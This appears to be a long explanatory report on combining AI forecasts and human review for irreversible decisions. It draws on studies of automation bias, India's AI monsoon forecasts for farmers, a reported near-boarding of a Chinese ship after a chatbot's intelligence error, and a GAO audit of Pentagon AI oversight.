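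The weaker bots probably also made some of the same mistakes, such as staying too close to 50%. If their errors had been independent and unbiased, they would mostly have cancelled, and the large team should have done well even though its weaker members had low skill. One likely reason for the shared mistakes is that many of the bots were built alike. In the spring, Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots, with different models but essentially the same prompt.

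A better test of diversity would compare teams of the same size whose members are about equally good. Aitchison and colleagues, from the forecasting company Mantic, came close to this with five models and 113 Metaculus questions. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with no more than three from any one model. The best team used two forecasts from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

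Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the best possible team score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. These differences are small, and the researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions, so the ranking of the models may not hold on other questions.

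### Three forecasts about the common cold

On Alexander's question about halving the rate of colds by 2040, the two AI systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and the human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Alexander found this near agreement encouraging, but it may add little support for the forecast if all three relied on the same evidence.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses a coin example to show why it matters whether experts who agree have seen the same evidence. The coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. An expert who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If a second expert also says 2/3 after watching the same flip, the right answer is still 2/3. If the second expert says 2/3 after watching a different flip, two flips have landed heads, and the right answer is 3/4.

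When forecasters agree, the probability implied by their combined evidence depends on the base rate they started from and on whether their evidence was separate. Suppose three forecasters, one of them human, each give a 7.5% probability of success. If they all started from a base rate of 20% and each found separate evidence against success, combining the evidence would give a probability of about 1%. If they started from 2% and each found separate evidence in favour, it would give nearly 60%. The probability stays at 7.5% only if they all used the same evidence.

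Shared evidence seems to be the best explanation for the agreement here. The first system, from FutureSearch, cited 212 sources, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its main reasons were facts that any competent researcher would find: more than 200 viruses cause colds, 50 years of work on vaccines had failed, and the project's own timetable was tight.

The agreement is still some evidence, because two systems are unlikely to make the same careless mistake. But it offers little protection against a mistaken assumption that all the forecasters share. According to FutureSearch's system, success would be very hard without a transformative acceleration from AI. If all three forecasters underestimated how much AI will speed up medicine, their forecasts are all too low.

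The human forecaster may not be a fully independent check either. Spiro compared the models' errors with those of Metaculus forecasters on questions that resolved before ChatGPT existed. People and models overestimated probabilities on largely the same kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing, though the correlation is based on only five categories of question. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) also cites evidence that language models with more accurate forecasts tend to follow human crowd forecasts more closely.

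### Five models and one sea wall

The council can use the same reasoning to work out when agreement should change its decision. Suppose the first model forecasts 80%, and the council gives that forecast a trust weight of 0.5, or 1:1 odds of being right. A second model that is right will also forecast 80%, while an unrelated model that knows nothing useful might have a one in five chance of doing so. If the second model agrees, the odds that 80% is right rise to 5:1 and the trust weight to 0.83. If a third independent model also agrees, the weight rises to 0.96.

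The council can wait a year behind the original barriers, so it should move immediately only if its trust weight exceeds about 0.93. Two independent confirmations would raise the weight above that threshold. If the other models would repeat the first one's answer whether or not it was right, the trust weight stays at 0.5 no matter how many agree, and the council should wait.

### Spread and uncertainty

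The spread of a group of forecasts measures only how much they differ from each other. A group that ranges from 78% to 82% looks more certain than one that ranges from 50% to 95%, but all of its forecasts could still be far from the truth.

Philosophers of climate science have discussed this problem because climate projections also come from groups of models. Research centres borrow code and assumptions from one another, and nobody chose the existing models to represent every plausible account of the climate. Climate scientists sometimes call such a group an "ensemble of opportunity". So if 18 of 20 models predict that a region will become drier, the probability of drying is not necessarily 90%.

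Agreement between models supports a prediction only under a further assumption, such as that at least one of the models is right about the matter. If that is true and they all agree, the prediction must be correct. But if every model leaves out the same process, their agreement shows only that they share the omission.

Weather forecasters can check their ensembles against what happens and widen the spread if it is too narrow, but climate scientists have to wait decades to do the same for a long-range projection.

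Discussion between models can make the spread of their answers misleading. Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread within teams fell by 93%, but the error that the copies shared hardly changed. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved by about as much. A council that read only the final answers would see almost complete agreement and might become much more confident, with almost no gain in accuracy.

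A wide spread can be misleading too. If the council adds several poor models to its panel, the forecasts will vary more, even though engineers know as much about the wall as before.

### Ways of combining forecasts

The simplest ways to combine forecasts are to take their mean or median. The median is less sensitive to a single extreme forecast, but the choice may hardly matter. Alur and colleagues found that a single run of Bridgewater's system had a Brier score of 0.1182, the mean of ten runs had 0.1140, and the median had 0.1138. Asking another language model to read the ten forecasts and produce its own gave a worse result than the mean, because the model gave outliers too much weight. This approach helped only when the second model could search for facts to resolve the disagreements.

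Another method is to give more weight to forecasters with better records. This would have helped the team of 274 bots, but it can also fill a panel with near-copies of the best model. Suppose a good model has an error variance of 1. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally good model lowers the variance to 0.95 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them with those of a worse model, with an error variance of 1.5, lowers it to about 0.75 if the correlation is only 0.2.

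Researchers can instead fit the weights to past results, which accounts for both accuracy and overlap. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested this on fifteen language models, and the fitted methods beat both the individual models and standard averages. Douven also distinguishes weakly correlated errors from forecasts that merely differ, because only weakly correlated errors reliably make a crowd more accurate. Fitting weights requires a long record on similar questions, which the council does not have.

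A third method, extremizing, pushes the average away from 50%. Alur and colleagues convert the probability to odds and raise them to the power of √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. In their tests, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

There are two reasons to extremize. First, language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, which can justify a correction even for a single model. Second, forecasters with different evidence each know only part of what the group knows, as with the two coin flips. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that forecasts from people who work closely together need little of this second correction, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that teams of superforecasters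 often need almost none, because they have already shared what they know. AI models that trained on similar text and read the same news are probably more like such a team than like forecasters with different evidence.

Extremizing forecasts that share their evidence counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose five models rely on the same survey of the wall, and all give 70%, the probability the survey supports. Extremizing raises this to 81%. If the council fully trusted that figure, it would act at once, but at 70% it should wait a year. If the models share a mistake and the wall is sound, extremizing also moves the forecast further from the truth.

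Extremizing can also move the average in the wrong direction. For the two engineers whose independent evidence raised their estimates from 20% to 40%, the right answer was about 64%, but pushing their average away from 50% would lower that average to 33%. When the reason for extremizing is that forecasters have separate evidence, the adjustment should be away from the base rate, which need not be 50%.

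### Testing for independence

A council can start by comparing the forecasters' sources. If two systems list their sources, the council can count how many appear on both lists and check whether the rest all repeat one original report. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that researchers report this overlap along with the variety of models. It also describes evidence that giving each AI agent different material prevents herding.

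The council can go further and withhold a source from the models. If every forecast falls from 80% to 30% without one engineering survey, the models' agreement counts as one piece of evidence, and the council should spend its money checking the survey. If the forecasts barely change, they may rest on something else, though the models could still share assumptions from their training.

A different method is a stronger check on an AI forecast than a different brand of model. An engineer who calculates the force of the waves is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model that relies on what it has read about other walls. The engineer's estimate is less independent if the engineer has already seen the AI forecast, so the council should ask for the estimate before sharing the forecast.

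Past errors are the most direct evidence. The council could check on old cases whether adding a second forecaster would have improved the first one's results. When Alur and colleagues combined their system with betting-market prices, the best mix gave about a third of the weight to the AI and two thirds to the market. On an easier set of 76 questions, the AI received most of the weight and the market price added nothing detectable. Whether a forecaster adds information depends on the questions, so the old cases need to resemble the new one.

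This test also needs many cases. If two models' errors on 20 old sea walls have a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77. An unlimited number of such models could provide as much information as 14 independent forecasters or as little as 1.3. With only 20 cases, the council would probably learn more from one inspection of the wall's foundations than from a sixth AI model.

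## Do people who check AI forecasts catch the errors?

A council that still doubts its forecast after asking several models will probably have a person review it before acting. Most institutions rely on this kind of check when an action is permanent. The reviewer may follow the machine's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is called automation bias. The reviewer may also reject the machine's advice when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion.

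The invented town shows how much each failure matters. Suppose the council will relocate unless the reviewer objects, and the only alternative is to stay. Let c be the chance that the reviewer stops an unnecessary move, and b the chance that they block a necessary one. Stopping an unnecessary move saves 40. Blocking a necessary one costs an extra 60, because the town loses 100 instead of 40. If the probability of failure is p, the review lowers the expected loss only when

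40c(1 − p) > 60bp

An error-prone reviewer can do more harm when the forecaster is right more often. To reduce the council's expected loss when p is 50%, the reviewer must be more than 1.5 times as likely to stop an unnecessary move as to block a necessary one. When p is 80%, they must be more than six times as likely. A reviewer who stops half of the unnecessary moves and blocks a tenth of the necessary ones lowers the expected loss by 7 when p is 50%, but raises it by 0.8 when p is 80%.

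### Following wrong advice

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list marked each of the five answers right or wrong, so the teachers could easily work out that the exercise deserved either an 8 or a 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had.

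In one experiment, teachers graded an exercise that they thought either a colleague or an AI had already marked. When the right grade was 8, teachers who thought a colleague had marked it were off by 1.4 points on average. The error was about 0.3 points (22%) larger for those who thought an AI had, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the right grade was 2, who they thought had marked it made no significant difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes this to people taking strictness as a sign of competence. An alarming forecast might be harder to overrule than a reassuring one for the same reason, though the experiment did not test forecasts.

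A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by 3 points. Teachers therefore left nearly half of that error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, and the AI label added much less error. The experiment is evidence against relying on a quick review of any work, whether by a person or an AI.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did the same two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had only ten seconds. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a level that matters for some genetic tests.

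Experts followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of the 560 judgments made with its help (7%), and from a wrong answer to a right one in 29. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI's help, but their decisions at the threshold were no better. The weather models that raised some farmers' costs had likewise done well on standard tests.

Some of the 38 errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and the experiment had no second round without AI for comparison. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, since 19 occurred with the time limit and 19 without it. It did seem to make them larger, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19, but that comparison rests on few cases. Across all the images, experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried, and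 more experienced experts gave it less weight.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when doing so takes effort. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half had to supply the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. They missed more errors than the others but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% compared with 66%). The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, which is harmful only if missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct figure.

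The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise. An error in a forecast about a sea wall is more likely to be of this last type. If the forecaster has compared the wall with the wrong kind of wall, its report may look as careful as a good one.

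### Rejecting right advice

Many experiments on automation bias use paid volunteers who have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports much weaker evidence of this bias when experts do work like their own. The four studies it found with no automation bias all tested experts on such work. But the teachers and pathologists were also experts, so expertise does not reliably prevent the bias.

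Military training may help people catch AI errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The public group's answers came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). Everyone judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

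Kahn and colleagues concentrated on the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see the right answer themselves. Cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. When it was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, skill at the task and other differences. Training is a plausible reason for the gap, though the cadets also took the survey three years after the public and knew more about AI. The researchers accept that they cannot prove the cause.

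Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. This is probably not strong evidence of algorithm aversion, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with a right first answer. Anyone who kept their answer in those rounds had not rejected anything. The researchers describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted a person's first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of those rounds, would produce about 519 rounds with advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 516. The figures for the public match in the same way.

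Better evidence for algorithm aversion comes from research cited by Beck and colleagues, in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate than people overall. A reviewer who remembers one wrong forecast may therefore be too quick to reject the next.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Few experiments have tested people who use AI to forecast real events. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions and let them consult a language model. One group's model had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

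Both assistants made people 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group. One question had an unusually large effect on the results. Without it, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

The experiment does not show whether people recognized that the assistant was overconfident. They may have discounted its more extreme numbers, or its information may have been useful enough to outweigh its flaws. The models were also from the GPT-4 generation, which forecast much less well than the best people. A good human forecaster had much more room to improve on their advice than on that of a system that matches superforecasters.

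### Less effort and too much confidence

People can rely on an AI too much and too little in the same decision. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI's probability that each statement was true, calibrated against the correct answers, and could also search the web.

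When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, which was no help, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly had something to add. When the AI gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%.

Participants checked less and still did not follow the AI. Their hurried searches produced weak evidence, which they then gave too much weight. The researchers found that this overconfidence explained most of the problem, and distrust of the AI explained little.

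Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand. The AI's evidence puts the odds at 4:1 in favour (80%), and a person's own search puts them at 2:1 against (33%). If the two are independent, the combined odds are 4 × ½, or 2:1 in favour (67%). According to the paper's estimates, participants in effect raised the AI's odds to the power of 0.8 and their own to the power of 1.6. This gives 3.03 × 0.33, or even odds, so a person who should lean towards "true" ends up undecided.

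The researchers therefore recommend letting the AI decide alone when it is confident and leaving the other cases to people. They tested this policy on a second group of participants:

| Who decides | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who always see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.9% |

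In the cases left to people, hiding the AI's probability from them lowered the policy's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

The AI in this experiment was GPT-4o, from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. The newer model would be right 86.4% of the time alone, and people who saw its probabilities would be right 83.0% of the time. Requiring a person to decide every case would lower accuracy by more than three percentage points. Under the recommended policy, people would decide about 14% of cases and accuracy would be 86.7%, slightly higher than the model's alone.

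### Automating a permanent decision

The argument for removing the reviewer whenever a good forecaster is confident, which these results seem to support, is much weaker for a permanent decision such as relocating a town than for checking facts.

The recommended policy treats all mistakes as equally bad and allows only two answers, but the town's two possible mistakes carry losses of 40 and 60, and the town may also be able to wait. If a calibrated AI gives a 70% chance of failure, the policy would classify the wall as one that will fail. A council that automatically moved in response would lose 40, while waiting a year behind the original barriers has an expected loss of 37.2. Agarwal and colleagues show that their method can use goals other than accuracy, so an institution could set different cut-offs for different losses, but it would need data on how its own reviewers perform at each probability.

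The policy also depends on a calibrated AI. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a fairly weak requirement, because anyone with past predictions and outcomes can correct the probabilities. That is reasonable for fact-checking, but a council may wait ten years for a single outcome. The advantage of automation was small. On statements that the AI rated 81% likely on average, people who saw the AI's probabilities were right about 78% of the time. If the AI had been even slightly overconfident, people might have matched it, because they would have caught some of its mistakes.

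A confident forecast may also be wrong because the situation is new. The weather model that had never trained on strong cyclones predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken, and its output contained no warning that the forecast might be wrong. If an institution automates the confident cases, nobody will review a forecast like that one. In fact-checking, someone would eventually notice a pattern of such errors and change the confidence cut-offs, but that correction would come too late to help a town that had already moved.

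A cursory human check is still not worthwhile. If reviewers pay less attention to confident forecasts, they may add little protection in these cases while still blocking some necessary moves. A council could instead automate only the steps it can undo. A forecast above 69% might automatically trigger a survey of the wall and a search for a new site, but the council would not start the move until people had examined the results.

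### Making the check better

The reviewer's powers matter as much as their judgment. In the earlier calculation, an objection cancelled the move. Suppose it instead delays the move by a year, during which the council finds out whether the wall will fail. Objecting to an unnecessary move then reduces the loss by 35, and objecting to a necessary one adds 11 on average. With p at 80%, the reviewer who objects to half of the unnecessary moves and a tenth of the necessary ones lowers the expected loss by 2.6, instead of raising it by 0.8. The delay helps only if the council learns something during the year.

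Reviewers are often advised to write down their own forecast before seeing the AI's. The cadets and pathologists did something like this, and some still accepted a wrong answer from the AI. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they don't show how much the precaution helps. Writing down a forecast could also make people more attached to an estimate they are already too confident in.

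A written estimate is still useful because a formula can combine it with the AI's. In the fact-checking experiment, a statistical model that reweighted people's answers and the AI's probabilities was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the people themselves. The model learned the weights from thousands of answers. A council has no such record, but it could at least agree on the weights before anyone sees the two forecasts.

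Effort helps people catch errors if it goes into checking the AI's figure rather than into disagreeing with it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only rejecting the figure created extra work. An institution could remove this incentive to accept the figure by requiring the same written explanation for either decision. It should also avoid short deadlines, given how the pathologists responded to them.

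It is less clear whether accountability helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that seem to affect automation bias. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants and found no meaningful improvement, but the bonus was only 75 pence, a much weaker incentive than having to answer for a flooded town. Fear of blame could also distort the decision. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. A reviewer who knows this might block a necessary relocation, expecting the council to be blamed more for moving people unnecessarily than for a flood that looked like bad luck.

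Another idea is to hide the AI's prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with breathing failure. For the conditions that the AI got wrong, the results were:

| | Right decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
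|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about their usual level, but clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they did without AI. Although they had confirmed they understood that a missing prediction was not an opinion either way, some may have taken it to mean that nothing was wrong. Town councillors might make the same assumption if a forecaster declined to give a probability. The experiment also gave the method an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold.

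The most promising remedy is to give the reviewer information that the AI does not have. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists did not perform better on average when they saw AI predictions, but did when they saw information about the patient that the AI lacked. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence, so they counted some evidence twice.

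The town should therefore send the reviewer to the wall instead of giving them only the AI's report. An engineer who has inspected the foundations can catch an error that looks reasonable in the report. The reviewer should also tell the council which of their evidence the AI has already used, so that nobody counts it twice.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much, known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. A reviewer could therefore be fully aware of it and still habitually reject good forecasts.

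The Act as passed in 2024 applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date, to December 2027 at the latest for systems in listed areas such as employment. An institution should therefore check which date applies to its system.

Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. A council could test its engineers' judgment by giving them a set of forecasts about old walls, some of them deliberately wrong, and counting how many bad forecasts they catch and how many good ones they reject. That would give it rough values for c and b. The test would need to be fairly large, because if the engineers caught 10 out of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to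 73%.

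## What happened when institutions acted on AI output

Experiments can show how often reviewers miss errors, but not how an institution behaves when its decisions have real consequences. In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture sent AI forecasts of the monsoon to 38 million farmers. In 2026 the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that relied on a chatbot's mistake. These cases, one success and one near miss, show how two institutions checked AI output and what each could learn afterwards, but they are little evidence of how often such output is right.

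### Sowing before the rain is certain

Much of India's farmland depends on a single rainy season of about four months. A farmer who sows after the first showers may lose the crop if a dry spell follows, and cannot sow the same seed again. Once the rain starts, it may also be too late to change crops, plant more land or skip the season and take a job in the city, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation of the forecasting models.

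India's weather service forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date correlates little with when the rains start elsewhere. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts the local start up to four weeks ahead. It defines the start as the first five-day wet spell that is at least as heavy as a typical one for the area, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. This excludes the false starts that ruin crops.

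### Testing the models before release

India's rains start only once a year, so forecasts of when they will start are hard to test. Most AI weather models were trained on data from 1979 to about 2018, which leaves only about six later seasons for testing. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) added earlier seasons by running the models for 1965 to 1978 and checking the forecasts against India's rain gauges. This was practical because AI models run quickly, but the data used to start those forecasts may be less accurate because it comes from before satellites.

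The team tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model. It counted false alarms separately from the average error, because a farmer who sows far too early may lose everything. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' dates for central India were about two days more accurate than the historical average date. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than that average in the recent seasons.

The ministry's programme used ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. The Chicago institute's announcement describes these two models as consistently better than the others, but Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was best on every measure and in every region, and that there were too few seasons for a definitive ranking. The physics-based model also did well, and practical considerations influenced the choice.

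### Blending AI with rainfall history

A forecast helps farmers only if it improves on what they already know. In one area, rainfall records give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who reaches 26 June without rain can rule out all the earlier dates:

P(start this week, given no start yet) = P(start this week) / P(no start yet)

This raises the chance from 9% to 42%, which implies that the rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years. A forecast of 25% would look like an improvement on 9%, but would mislead a farmer who had noticed that the fields were still dry.

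Aitken and colleagues therefore required forecasts to beat the updated historical probability, not the fixed one. The AI models alone did not meet this standard for forecasts more than a week ahead. Their raw probabilities were also overconfident.

The solution was a statistical formula, fitted to past seasons, that combined the updated historical probability with each AI model's rainfall forecasts. The formula gives an AI forecast of five wet days more weight when the rains usually start in earnest, and less when a dry spell is likely to follow. This also works around a limit of the AI models, which would have to forecast rainfall 60 days ahead to identify a true start 30 days ahead. Current models cannot do that with any skill. The formula also avoids counting the same evidence twice when its sources overlap.

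For seasons from 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than that of the updated historical probabilities. The advantage shrank for longer-range forecasts but persisted up to four weeks ahead. The blend also beat every fixed weighted average of its components, even when the researchers chose the weights with hindsight. However, the AI models had trained on many of these seasons, which may have inflated the results. For seasons from 1965 to 1978, the gains were smaller and persisted up to three weeks ahead.

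### Why farmers received probabilities

Aitken and colleagues argue against simply telling farmers to sow or wait, as the ministry could have done. They say the right choice depends on facts the forecaster does not know, such as whether a farmer has irrigation, savings or a relative with a job outside farming.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start, and that sowing early gains a farmer 10 if the rains continue. A farmer with irrigation loses 10 in a false start, so sowing early is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. A farmer without irrigation loses 40, so sowing early is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. Telling both farmers to sow early, or both to wait, would be wrong for one of them, but each can use the 30% probability to work out what to do.

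Probabilities help only if farmers understand them, so the programme tested its wording in focus groups. The probabilities also need to be calibrated, because some farmers will accept them as given instead of combining them with their own knowledge.

### The 2025 season

The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, but by 29 May it had stalled, and it did not advance again for more than two weeks. Farmers further north might reasonably have expected an early season too, given the early start.

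In forecasts that started from the weather on 20 May, both AI models had predicted this pattern of heavy rain in the south followed by almost three dry weeks across much of central India. Over the season, the blend's Brier score was about 20% better than that of the fixed historical record. Much of that lead came from the unusual weather, which made the historical record a poor guide. The blend was about as accurate as in a normal year.

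Delivery was less successful. The programme sent forecasts for 28 areas, each two degrees of latitude by two of longitude. In seven, the rains had started by the agricultural definition before the first forecast went out. Aitken and colleagues exclude these areas from the accuracy figures. That is fair when judging the model, but a late forecast was as little use to farmers there as a wrong one.

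The season was also one test of the system, not 38 million, because one weather pattern determined the outcome for most of the country. If the blend had missed the pause, a great many farmers could have sown too early at once. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who switched to more lucrative crops because of the forecast, told the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth that its accuracy had increased his trust. That is understandable, but the tests on earlier seasons are a much better reason to trust the system than one good year.

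### Did the forecasts change what farmers did?

In surveys about the 2025 forecasts, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their plans, which suggests that many took the forecasts seriously. The surveys are weaker evidence of how much the forecasts influenced their decisions, because farmers adjust their plans every year as the weather develops, and the answers depend on farmers' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done.

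An earlier study in the state of Telangana addressed that problem. Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues chose at random which of about 250 villages would receive a forecast of the monsoon's start, so the difference between villages with and without the forecast shows its effect. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who received good news spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. The experiment does not measure the effect of the 2025 messages, which carried a different forecast and went to far more people.

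Aitken and colleagues conclude that one season's yields cannot settle a forecast's value. For example, a farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed, which yields less in a good year. If the rain arrives on time, the harvest will be smaller than the neighbours', even though the seed was sensible insurance. The researchers recommend checking whether farmers change their decisions, but this test assumes that farmers understand the forecast correctly. A badly calibrated forecast could also change just as many decisions and leave people worse off.

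Michael Kremer, an economist who helps lead the Chicago project, estimated that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. He made the estimate before the team had surveyed farmers about the 2025 season, so it does not measure what they gained.

### The ship that wasn't carrying weapons parts

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was wrong, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

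*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format seems to have made the claim look as if it came from normal analysis.

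U.S. commanders acted on a report that contained a chatbot's error. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board a Chinese ship. The operation stopped only when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and discovered the error. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, it stopped before any action on the water, and the ship continued its voyage.

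CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. One said the episode "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was bound. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the military could have waited before losing the chance to intercept it.

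The chatbot's claim was about cargo already on board, not a future event, so officials could check it against existing evidence. That makes the case more worrying in one way, because forecasts are harder to check. If the claim had been that the ship would collect weapons parts the following month, no cargo list could have shown that it was wrong.

The case also shows the value of checking evidence instead of conclusions. Experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers often leave an AI's mistakes in place, and here several people seem to have accepted a report that looked normal. The officials who caught the error went back to its source, and they appear to have learned only then that AI had produced the central claim. People who don't know that a claim came from an AI have no reason to ask how much to trust AI on that subject.

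When a danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the system makes few mistakes. Suppose one in every 1,000 ships an analyst asks about is carrying weapons parts. A chatbot that always detects them, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other ships, will raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 ships. About 10 of those will be false, so an alarm has only a 9% chance of being right.

Nobody outside the military can calculate the error rate. CNN's sources said similar mistakes had happened before, but not how many, and correct reports rarely make the news. Any count would also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

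### What auditors found at the Pentagon

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's oversight of AI in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February, and that its January strategy emphasized adopting AI faster. One central office writes guidance on responsible use, and each part of the military is responsible for carrying it out.

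*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the central office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news site's summary of the audit. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

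GAO also surveyed ten parts of the military, including Special Operations Command, about one use of AI each. In four cases respondents said no requirements matched the Defense Department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. An analyst working with secret intercepts would need the department's tools for responsible AI on classified systems, but a Marine Corps response said they were not available there, according to Bot Mutiny.

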